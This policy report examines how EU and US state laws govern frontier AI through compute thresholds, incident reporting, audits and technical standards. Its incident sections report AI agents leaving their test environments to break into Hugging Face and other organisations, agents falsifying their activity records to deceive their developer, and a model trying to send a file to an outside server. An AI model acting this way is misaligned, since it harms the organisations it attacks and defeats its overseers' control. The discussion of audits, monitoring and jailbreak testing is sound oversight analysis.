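Outsiders can roughly check large training-compute totals, because suppliers and landlords can notice a site big enough to train a model with 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, and it can even be spotted in satellite images. A run of 10^25 FLOP in the same time needs only a tenth as many chips, too few to identify reliably by satellite. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP covers more of the models that matter, but enforcing it depends more on developers' honesty.

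### Ways to repair the threshold

Political pressure in Europe has been to raise the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher one to ease the burden on their own companies. Ansari cites a proposal by Erben and colleagues to move it to 10^26 and review it regularly. The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, which it adopts itself but Parliament or the member states can block. Article 51 requires the Commission to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

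The Commission listed a review of the threshold among its 2026 priorities but postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models were likely to cross the threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, dated 27 July 2026, still sets the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations.

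Each proposed repair can be tried on two models that current laws miss, DeepSeek-V3 in Europe and GPT-5 in the American states.

| Repair | DeepSeek-V3 under EU law | GPT-5 under state law | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the EU number to 10^26 | Still missed | No change | The EU would lose GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 405B |
| Lower both numbers to 10^24 | Caught | Caught | Many more developers to supervise |
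| Add capability tests | Caught if someone tests it | Caught | Someone must choose which models to test |
| Count users | Caught only through hosted services | Caught | Nobody counts the users of downloaded copies |
| Bind companies by research spending | Depends on the sum | Caught | Small developers stay outside |

Raising the compute threshold makes sense if the Commission lacks the staff to supervise dozens of providers, but it misses models that are capable for their size. Lowering it covers those models, along with many developers who pose no particular danger and would have to produce evidence of that.

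Capability tests are a more direct measure of what lawmakers care about, and Article 51 already allows the Commission to classify models by benchmarks. But a test needs a finished model, so it comes too late to affect how the developer protects the weights during training. The result also depends on how hard the tester tries. AISI's experiments showed that models do much better on hacking tasks with larger token budgets, so a legal test would have to fix a budget, and a criminal could use more tokens than that. A developer that wants a low score might also put less effort into the test.

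FLOP counts and capability tests would work better together than either does alone. Developers who train a model above a low threshold, such as 10^24 FLOP, could be required to run a short set of tests for dangerous abilities, and only those whose models scored high would take on the heavier duties. The burden on other developers would be small, and DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 would both have had to take the tests.

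User numbers are a good guide to some harms, because a flaw in a model with 100 million users affects more people than the same flaw in a model with few users. Annex XIII presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. But regulators can count users only after release, and the count is a poor guide to misuse, since it leaves out a criminal group running a private copy.

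### Binding the company instead of the model

A law could also cover all general-purpose models from any developer above a certain size. SB 53's revenue test instead narrows the group of companies that pass its FLOP test, because a company must pass both to count as a large frontier developer.

Using company size as the only test would solve several problems. A developer could not escape regulation by training ten models with 5 × 10^25 FLOP each instead of one with 5 × 10^26. Its duties would not change when it moved compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning or inference. Auditors already check companies' accounts, but not their FLOP counts. And some of the most serious risks, such as theft of weights or careless use of unreleased models, come more from how a company runs itself than from any single model.

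Spending on AI research is a better measure of size than revenue. A laboratory with billions from investors but no products has no revenue, while a large retailer with a modest model has plenty. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Not all of that was research, but a threshold of $1 billion a year would still cover Anthropic and companies of similar size by a wide margin. Small errors in measuring spending would then matter less than small errors in a FLOP count do now.

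A threshold based on AI research spending would raise different legal problems. Statutes would need to define AI research, or a car maker working on driver assistance might count. They would also have to add up spending across subsidiaries, as SB 53 does with affiliates' revenue, and a regulator in Sacramento or Brussels could have trouble getting reliable accounts from a private Chinese company.

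Rules based on company size can still miss small developers with dangerous models. Research spending, like computing power, is concentrated because the best models cost a great deal to build. If better algorithms or distillation made a cheap model dangerous, its developer could stay under a spending threshold as easily as under a FLOP threshold. A company-based rule therefore works well when the leading developers change how they build models, but poorly when many more people can build them.

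### Duties that shrink when the threshold misses

The newest laws use a FLOP count to determine who must report incidents and undergo audits, although these requirements concern events and companies and don't on their face depend on chips.

| Duty | Who owes it | What decides the scope |
|---|---|---|
| EU: test for systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the weights | Providers of models with systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP, or designation |
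| California: report critical safety incidents | Frontier developers, about their frontier models | 10^26 FLOP |
| California: publish and follow a safety framework | Large frontier developers | 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue |
| Illinois: undergo a yearly independent audit | Large frontier developers | 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue |

California's SB 53 applies its compute threshold twice, first to the company and then to the model. OpenAI is almost certainly a frontier developer because of GPT-4.5 or a later model. But developers are required to report an incident only if it involves a frontier model. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, GPT-5 isn't one, so OpenAI would have no duty under SB 53 to tell the state about a disaster GPT-5 caused, though the law encourages voluntary reports of such incidents.

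The same gap would narrow audits in Illinois. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the state's Act as the first American law to require yearly independent audits. Under the engrossed bill, the auditor checks whether the developer has met the requirements for its safety framework and transparency reports, and those requirements apply to frontier models. An auditor could therefore find a company fully compliant without examining its most widely used model, if that model isn't a frontier model.

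EU law is most lenient towards small open-weight models. Providers of open-weight models with a suitable free licence don't have to write technical documentation or, if they are based abroad, appoint an EU representative, unless the model has systemic risk. DeepSeek-V3 falls below the 10^25 threshold, so if its licence qualifies, its developer only has to provide a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. The developer doesn't have to report serious incidents under the rules for general-purpose models unless the Commission designates the model as having systemic risk.

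A small change in drafting would close the gap for large companies. Once a developer has exceeded the threshold with one model, the law's duties could apply to all of that developer's general-purpose models, which would cover GPT-5 again without changing the threshold. The change would not reach a small laboratory that never exceeds it. When the California legislature passed SB 53, it noted that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and that it might then need to legislate again.

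## Incident reporting

California and Brussels use compute thresholds to decide which developers must report, but incidents trigger the reports. Developers know much more than governments about how their models misbehave, and few companies publicise their failures unprompted. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing California's SB 53, treats the law largely as a way to gather evidence for later rules.

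### The parts of a reporting system

An incident reporting system needs rules for what counts as an incident, who must report it, to whom and how fast, who may read the report, and how the person who files it is protected. The definition of an incident matters most, because the other rules don't apply to events outside it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) lists four "critical safety incidents".

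- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law reserves this term for a single event that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and a person dies or is injured.
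- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A thief could therefore copy the weights of the strongest model in California, and the developer would not have to report the theft under the first item until someone was hurt.

Reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. They must include only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description and whether the developer was using the model internally. The public can't request them under the state's open-records law, but the office may pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. From 2027 it must also publish an anonymised yearly summary. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large frontier developer for a failure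 to report. Smaller frontier developers must file the same reports but face no penalty under that provision.

Employees are the other source of information. SB 53 protects those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Late amendments narrowed this group, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). Other employees can rely on the state's general whistleblower law when they report a violation, but that law helps less if they have seen an alarming event that no law required the company to report.

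### What aviation gets from its reports

In December 1974, the crew of a TWA airliner approaching Washington misunderstood how low they were cleared to fly and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the warning to other airlines.

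The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 to collect reports of errors and near misses from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for the system, but the space agency NASA runs it, because NASA has no power to punish anyone who reports. NASA removes names before it shares a report. The FAA usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents, and operators must report accidents separately to the National Transportation Safety Board.

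The Aviation Safety Reporting System receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, which is good evidence that people will describe their own mistakes if they are protected and the recipient can't punish them. It is harder to establish how much safer the system has made flying, since aircraft, cockpit warning systems and training improved over the same decades. Voluntary reports also can't show how often a problem occurs. Aviation accident investigators have advantages that AI investigators lack. Aircraft are registered, pilots hold licences and airliners carry flight recorders, so there is seldom any doubt about which machine was involved.

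### Duties and deadlines

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The four critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | The same four | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, in force since August 2025 | Serious incidents, such as a death, serious harm to health or property, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay" | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
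| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office |
| | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | |
| | Death | 10 days | |
| | Other serious harm | 15 days | |

Both state laws also give a developer 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* is the source for the New York deadline. The code of practice is voluntary, and companies that sign it, including OpenAI and Anthropic, use it to show that they comply with the Act. After their first report, signatories must send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

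All the fixed deadlines start when the developer finds out about the incident. In California, the clock starts when the developer discovers the incident, and under the EU code it starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. The memo New York's governor issued on signing the RAISE Act started the 72 hours once the developer had determined that a critical safety incident had occurred, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A developer that rarely examines its own logs could therefore leave an incident unreported for months without missing any of these deadlines.

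### The incidents of 2026

Several AI agents got out of their developers' tests in 2026 and into other organisations' systems.

| Event | When it happened | When outsiders learned of the AI's role | Who told them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models entered three organisations' systems | From April | July | Anthropic |
| Agents hijacked a German website | May | September | Reuters, which linked them to OpenAI |
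| An agent accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer | 18 June | 10 September | The government was told 84 days after the event |
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-weight models | 11 to 13 July | 16 July | Hugging Face |

The Hugging Face breach came to light fastest because the victim noticed it. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself, KQED reported, and disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had carried it out, though it did not know whose agent it was. On 20 July OpenAI traced the attack to its own tests, and it said so publicly the next day. According to Saunders, in *The Model Hacked Its Own Exam*, a blog post that relays Reuters' reporting, OpenAI's logs had contained evidence of the attack's source for more than a week, and Hugging Face had called the FBI before OpenAI contacted it. OpenAI told Reuters that the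 news agency's reporting contained several inaccuracies but did not specify them.

OpenAI publicly disclosed the attack within a day of tracing it, faster than any deadline in the table would have required. A shorter deadline would not have helped, because the delay came earlier, while the company did not know what its own agents had done.

### Which duties applied

On 10 August an official from California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) had reached a similar but more cautious conclusion in July. Nobody was killed or injured and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only SB 53's item on deception, which has three conditions, could apply.

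One condition was that the agents had deceived OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena thought this uncertain because nobody outside the company yet knew whether the agents had hidden what they were doing. The deception also had to fall outside a test designed to elicit it, and it arguably did, since the test measured hacking skill in a closed environment. It also had to show a materially higher catastrophic risk, which was the hardest condition to meet because the breach did limited damage. A later investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that the agents had falsified some of their activity records. This strengthens the case that they deceived OpenAI but adds little evidence of a higher catastrophic risk.

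California's law therefore probably did not require a report, so OpenAI did not break it by not filing one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* says the same of the incidents at Anthropic and Meta. The New York and Illinois laws use the same definition and were not yet in force.

European law fits more closely, because the code of practice expressly covers serious cybersecurity breaches. If the code applied to the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had until 25 July to file its first report. But the AI Act exempts research and testing on models before they reach the market, and one of the two models involved was unreleased. The AI Office must keep such reports confidential, so OpenAI may have filed one in addition to its public post. The German website incident is more awkward for OpenAI because it took place in the EU and became public through the press.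 OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, but that does not establish when it knew that its agents had taken over the site.

The 84 days in the Medicare case are more than five times the longest fixed deadline in the table. It is unclear whether anyone broke a duty, because that depends on when the developer found out and whether any of these laws covered an intrusion in Australia that injured nobody. Australia's data-breach law puts the duty to notify on the organisation that holds the personal data, which can't report an intrusion it doesn't know about. The duty begins once the organisation has reasonable grounds to believe that a breach likely to cause serious harm has occurred. If it only suspects such a breach, it must assess what happened.

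California has since turned to other laws. On 16 November its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law. He called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that the suit also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas mostly with public material and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has been open about the problem and that Bonta is singling it out for something every major laboratory has found. No court has yet tested the allegations.

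### Widening the definition

The governor's expert panel recommended in November that California cut its reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, require reports of more kinds of incident, and protect contractors and former employees who speak out, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Governor Newsom then asked legislators to pass a bill within 30 days, before he leaves office, according to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. Requiring reports of more kinds of incident would probably do more than shortening the deadline.

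Arnold and Llerena want developers to report whatever is most likely to change the government's understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behaviour, advanced hacking or biological abilities, and security failures, whether or not anyone was harmed. To limit the burden, a developer could send a brief notice at once, add details after containing the problem, and cover less urgent events in periodic reports. The Office of Emergency Services takes the opposing view, that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The concern about volume is fair, but the present definition has missed every incident of the summer, so it could be made much broader without making every incident reportable.

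A wider definition could also reward developers for not looking for incidents. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI has proposed a remedy, a legal duty to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another company's security. Combined with a wider definition, this duty would make failing to monitor a violation too.

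Bonta's suit may discourage other companies from reporting incidents, because OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach voluntarily and the state sued it over the same breach four months later. Aviation addresses this problem by protecting reports of near misses while leaving accidents open to investigation and penalties. Under a similar rule, a developer would be protected if it promptly reported catching an agent trying to leave a test, but not if its agent had broken into another company.

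### When no developer is watching

All these duties depend on the developer being able to see what its model did. Someone who runs an open-weight model on a private server keeps the only logs, and a criminal won't send them to a regulator. Other people have to notice the incident, and each sees only part of it.

| Who might report | What they can usually tell | What they usually can't |
|---|---|---|
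| The victim | When it happened and what was damaged | Which model was used, and by whom |
| A cloud provider that rents out chips | The customer's name, payments and internet addresses | What the customer was computing |
| A company that hosts the model for others | The account, the requests and the answers | What harm followed |
| An organisation that uses the model in its work, such as a hospital | What the system did and who was hurt | Why the model behaved that way |
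| The developer who published the weights | How it trained the model | That anything happened |

EU data-protection law already requires an organisation to notify the authorities within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach of personal data, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The rule applies whether the intruder was a person, a closed model or a downloaded one. It was written for victims who can't yet name their attacker. Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap* raises this problem in discussing the Hugging Face breach, noting that a victim may have to make legal decisions before anyone knows what attacked it. Regulators could learn much more from these notices if they also asked about signs of an AI agent.

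A part of the EU AI Act that has yet to take effect will require organisations that use AI in high-risk areas, such as recruitment or medical devices, to report serious incidents to the system's provider and the authorities. This duty depends on what the system is used for, regardless of how much compute went into training the model.

California also lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, but this channel depends on compute because all four kinds of incident involve a frontier model. A bank attacked by an open-weight model below the 10^26 threshold would have no critical safety incident to report. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. That made sense when lawmakers expected the important information to come from a few large companies, but more of it will come from others as dangerous models spread.

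### Tracing an incident to a model

OpenAI could link the Hugging Face attack to its models because it had run them on its own systems and kept records. When an attack involves a downloaded model, investigators have to rely on other evidence.

Investigators can trace internet addresses to a rented server and ask the provider who paid for it, if the provider checks its customers' identities. They can also compare the attacker's commands, code and typical errors with the output of known models, but this is much weaker evidence, because distillation makes a student model resemble its teacher and the software around a model shapes its behaviour. If the police seize the machine, they can compare the model's weights with published ones. An exact copy is easy to recognise. Fine-tuning usually changes each parameter only slightly, so a comparison can still reveal the original model.

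Tracing an incident to a model is easier when the person reporting it installed the model. The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* mentions that the AI company Cohere reported that Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during an isolated test. The account is brief and second-hand, but Cohere knew which model it was testing. A company that buys a product built on a renamed model may not know which model it is using. Requiring businesses to record the base model and version behind each AI product they sell or use would close this gap for honest users, who probably account for most accidents, but not for deliberate attacks.

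Tracing an incident to an open-weight model is also less useful, because the developer can't repair copies people have already downloaded. A warning has to reach everyone who runs a copy, and nobody has a list of those people.

### How much value reporting keeps

The legal duty to report incidents survives the spread of computing power, at least where harm or use triggers it, but the reports will become less informative. As more incidents come from privately run copies of models, regulators will receive more accounts of damage and fewer explanations of what caused it. They will hear about almost no near misses, because only the operator sees those.

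Other organisations can still learn which flaw to repair from a victim's report that doesn't identify the model, and they need that information whoever the attacker was. Reports from the leading developers may also become more useful for a while. AISI estimated in July that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. If so, open-weight models about as capable as those that attacked Hugging Face could be available between late 2026 and early 2027. OpenAI predicted in its announcement that such incidents would become more common as models with strong hacking abilities spread, according to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. On AISI's estimate, each incident at a leading developer would give four to seven months' warning, and a delay of 84 days would use up between 40% and 70% of that time.

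Requiring more organizations to report also produces more reports to read. A handful of frontier developers may file a few dozen a year, which a small office could study closely. Extending the duty to every hospital, bank and software company that uses AI could produce tens of thousands, many of them trivial or about the same fault. *Trust but Verify* lists how to sort incident information among the choices California has to make early. NASA manages a comparable number of aviation reports with analysts who know the field, and a state disaster agency would have to hire or borrow analysts who know AI before it could do the same.

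## Audits and technical standards

An incident report contains what a company found in its own records, while an audit lets outsiders examine those records, even before anything goes wrong. An outsider with the right access might have found the evidence of the Hugging Face attack in OpenAI's logs sooner than the company did.

### What an auditor examines

An audit of an AI developer can cover its documents, its models, its security and its conduct.

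- Documents include risk assessments, training records, incident logs and notes of the decision to release a model.
- To check a model's behaviour, testers give it tasks that would reveal dangerous abilities, such as hacking, or bad conduct, such as lying about what it has done.
- A security check asks whether an intruder or an employee could copy the weights, and whether an agent could get out of its test environment.
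- To judge conduct, the auditor compares what the company does with the safety rules it has published.

Tests of behaviour support only limited conclusions. If a model passes n independent tests without misbehaving, a tester can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 clean tests, the model could still fail as often as once in 1,000 attempts, or 10,000 times a day if it handled ten million similar requests a day. This bound holds only if the tests resemble real use. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research doubts that testers can learn much from the results about settings they did not try, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that results vary more as testers move from a single model to groups of agents.

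Someone who can only send questions to a finished model learns only how it answers. An auditor also needs the training data and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, to find out whether training rewarded deception. The auditor has to talk to staff in private to find out whether managers ignored a warning. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes four conditions Anthropic has set for outside evaluators of its strongest models: the expertise to notice when a test has failed, for instance because the model was only pretending to behave; independence from the company; access that extends to training and safeguards; and freedom to publish.

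Giving auditors access makes them targets too. METR (2026), which holds confidential material from several laboratories, reported that in March attackers stole a key to the account it uses for public models. It also reported that in May attackers probed its systems, trying and failing to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake.

### What makes an auditor independent

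In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the following year, after Andersen had approved accounts that hid large debts. In response, Congress barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and created a public board to inspect audit firms.

Congress still lets companies choose and pay their auditors, which leaves a conflict of interest. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested the effect of removing that control. Factories there normally hired the auditors who measured their pollution. Those auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. In a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers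 assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. Auditors in this group were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

Pollution is easier to measure than the safety of an AI model, so repeat measurements would be less conclusive for AI. Still, the Gujarat result is a good reason to care about who hires the auditor, and the American rules of 2026 all leave that choice to the developer.

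### The audit rules of 2026

| Measure | Who has to act | What it involves | Starting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | A yearly independent audit | January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | Registration with the state before selling certain audits | January 2029 |
| California SB 813 | A state agency | Criteria for recognising expert auditors, whom companies may use or ignore | Criteria due by January 2028 |
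| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models | Access for the Commission when it evaluates a model | August 2026 |
| White House accord | Six companies | Voluntary work with an outside auditor or evaluator | September 2026 |

The Illinois auditor must assess the developer's internal controls as well as its compliance, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The developer must provide whatever the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The engrossed version of the bill allowed the developer to make the auditor read sensitive files on its premises without taking notes. Under that version, neither party could have a financial interest in the other, and payment could not depend on the result. The developer would then have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report,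 and the attorney general would also see only a redacted version.

The Illinois auditor mainly checks whether a company has kept promises it wrote itself. A European scandal over breast implants shows how such an audit can miss a danger. The French manufacturer PIP filled implants with cheap industrial silicone while the German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved its quality system. TÜV visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 without testing an implant or examining the company's purchase records. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that European law had not imposed a general duty to do either. An AI auditor who confirms that a developer completed its risk assessment, but never tests the model, could miss a danger in the same way.

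A yearly audit is also slow for this industry. Open-weight models catch up so quickly that by the time an auditor reports on a model, anyone may well be able to download one of similar ability.

The two California laws prepare for audits without requiring any. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes a public registry where auditors must disclose information about themselves and people can report misconduct. Auditors who break the rules can lose their registration. An earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from taking a job with an audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit.

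Under SB 813, the state will recognise "independent verification organizations" that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks. These organizations may charge the companies they assess market rates, but the fee may not depend on the outcome. No company has to hire one, according to the text of the law reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Senator Jerry McNerney's office calls the law the first AI safety law of its kind in the nation. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that the two laws are a first step towards later audit requirements, and that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

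The EU has gone furthest in giving a public body the power to audit models. If documents don't settle whether a provider complies, or if a model may pose a systemic risk, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These powers also cover smaller general-purpose models, though the provisions on systemic risk apply only to the strongest models.

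American federal policy is weaker. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord. NPR reports that they promised to monitor their systems' capabilities and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to have an independent assessor review their safety practices. The companies choose the assessor, and no Chinese developer signed the accord.

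Congress has considered stricter proposals. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) analysed one that would require testing by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement's strength would depend on CAISI's staffing. The institute suggests that because there are about five leading laboratories, government testing might be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors. According to Lau and colleagues, Representative Lori Trahan was in November reworking another bill, the FRONTIER Act, to add audits of AI systems that help build new models.

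### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in September to embed outside evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator works among the staff for weeks or months and can follow a problem from one team to another.

In October Anthropic went first, giving six METR employees company computers, office space and internal access similar to that of its own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The METR employees can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto publication, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Other evaluators have less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing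 the chemical and biological weapons chapter of an Anthropic risk report, needs the company's approval.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom bank regulators place inside the largest banks. But bank examiners are public officials whose agency can order a bank to change, whereas METR can publish a finding but has no authority to make Anthropic act on it. Even the power to order changes is sometimes not enough. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open findings from its supervisors when it failed in 2023.

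OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the task, the assessors can get checkpoints, source code and training data, and can talk with researchers. Six people from Apollo will spend four months looking for signs that models could secretly work against the company. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce will review the company's own tests, and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly advise OpenAI's researchers.

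The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of evaluators but argued that the terms fall well short of Altman's pledge. The projects are short, the evaluators can't read the company's internal messages, and none of the evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose that it declined, which gives OpenAI some reason to confirm it.

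Evaluators also depend on employees who feel safe talking to them. According to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), OpenAI dismissed three researchers in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they communicated with evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two said former colleagues were now afraid to speak to outsiders.

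Evaluators' financial ties to laboratories are a further problem. Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was the consultancy Accenture, which it pays directly and with which it already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that no embedded evaluator should have other significant business with the laboratory it assesses. The Enron case supports their argument. Nonprofits with their own funding avoid this conflict, but they depend on donors and still need the laboratory's permission to enter.

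Reviews completed so far suggest that giving auditors access produces useful findings. In early 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, which Anthropic could then fix.

Reviews of written risk reports are harder for readers to check. For a pilot in 2025, METR had access to unredacted internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees (METR, 2025). METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic's February report relied heavily on non-public evidence, including a staff survey and internal tests that the report only summarised. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. Such a review can catch weak reasoning by an honest company, but it would be much less reliable against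 a company that selected the evidence to mislead.

### What is left to audit when a model is public

None of this work requires scarce chips. An auditor needs to be able to find the company and get access to it, either with its consent or because a regulator compels it. Concentration helps by keeping the number of companies small. Apollo's project takes about two person-years. If a full audit needed four projects of that size, auditing five leading developers would take 40 person-years annually, and auditing 500 would take 4,000. Few people have the skills, so governments would have to settle for lighter checks on most companies.

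Anyone with a suitable server can test an open-weight model as part of an audit, but only the developer can show how it trained the model.

| What the auditor wants to know | Closed model, willing developer | Open-weight model, unwilling developer abroad | Company using a downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the model behaves | Testable with the developer's permission | Testable by anyone | Testable in the setting where it works |
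| What training rewarded | Visible in training records | Limited to what the developer published | Usually unknown |
| Whether the developer follows its safety rules | Visible from inside | Unknown | Only the user's own rules are open to a check |
| Who can act on a flaw | The developer, for every user | The developer, for new versions only | The user, by repairing or replacing its copy |

Government testers already evaluate open-weight models, which they can do without the developer's consent. The House Homeland Security Committee cites a finding by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that a recent model from Zhipu was the most capable open-weight model yet released for cyber tasks. In 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested DeepSeek's models with a common jailbreaking technique. The most secure of them answered 94% of plainly malicious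 requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

Such a test can warn buyers, but even a recall order from the Commission would not reach copies people have already downloaded, and a developer with no staff or assets in Europe might ignore the fine. The remaining option is to audit the companies that use the model, and auditors need an agreed description of what those companies should do.

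### How a technical standard gains force

Technical standards provide that description. Committees of engineers, companies and officials usually write them, and following them is voluntary until someone attaches a consequence to not doing so.

Legislators can give a technical standard legal effect by referring to it in a law. Under the EU AI Act, a company that follows a harmonised standard (one that European standards bodies wrote at the Commission's request) is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. This applies once the Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A company may comply in another way, but must then prove that its method is good enough. The Texas AI law, in force since January 2026, offers a defence to a company that finds its own violation through an internal review while substantially following NIST's guidance on generative AI.

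Buyers can write a standard into a contract, even for suppliers in countries that don't require it by law. Insurers can make it a condition of cover. In 1894, American fire insurers backed the testing laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, because untested electrical equipment was costing them money. AI insurance could work the same way, but since January 2026 American insurers have had standard wording for excluding generative AI from general liability policies, and an insurer that excludes the harm has no reason to inspect its customers for it.

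Courts use standards as evidence of what a careful company would have done, but they don't treat compliance as a complete excuse. In a 1932 case about barges lost in a storm, an American appeals court held the owners of two tugs liable for not carrying working radios, although few tugs had them at the time. SB 813 similarly treats an audit to a recognised standard as "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. An AI company that follows a weak standard may therefore still lose in court, which gives it some reason to do more than the standard requires.

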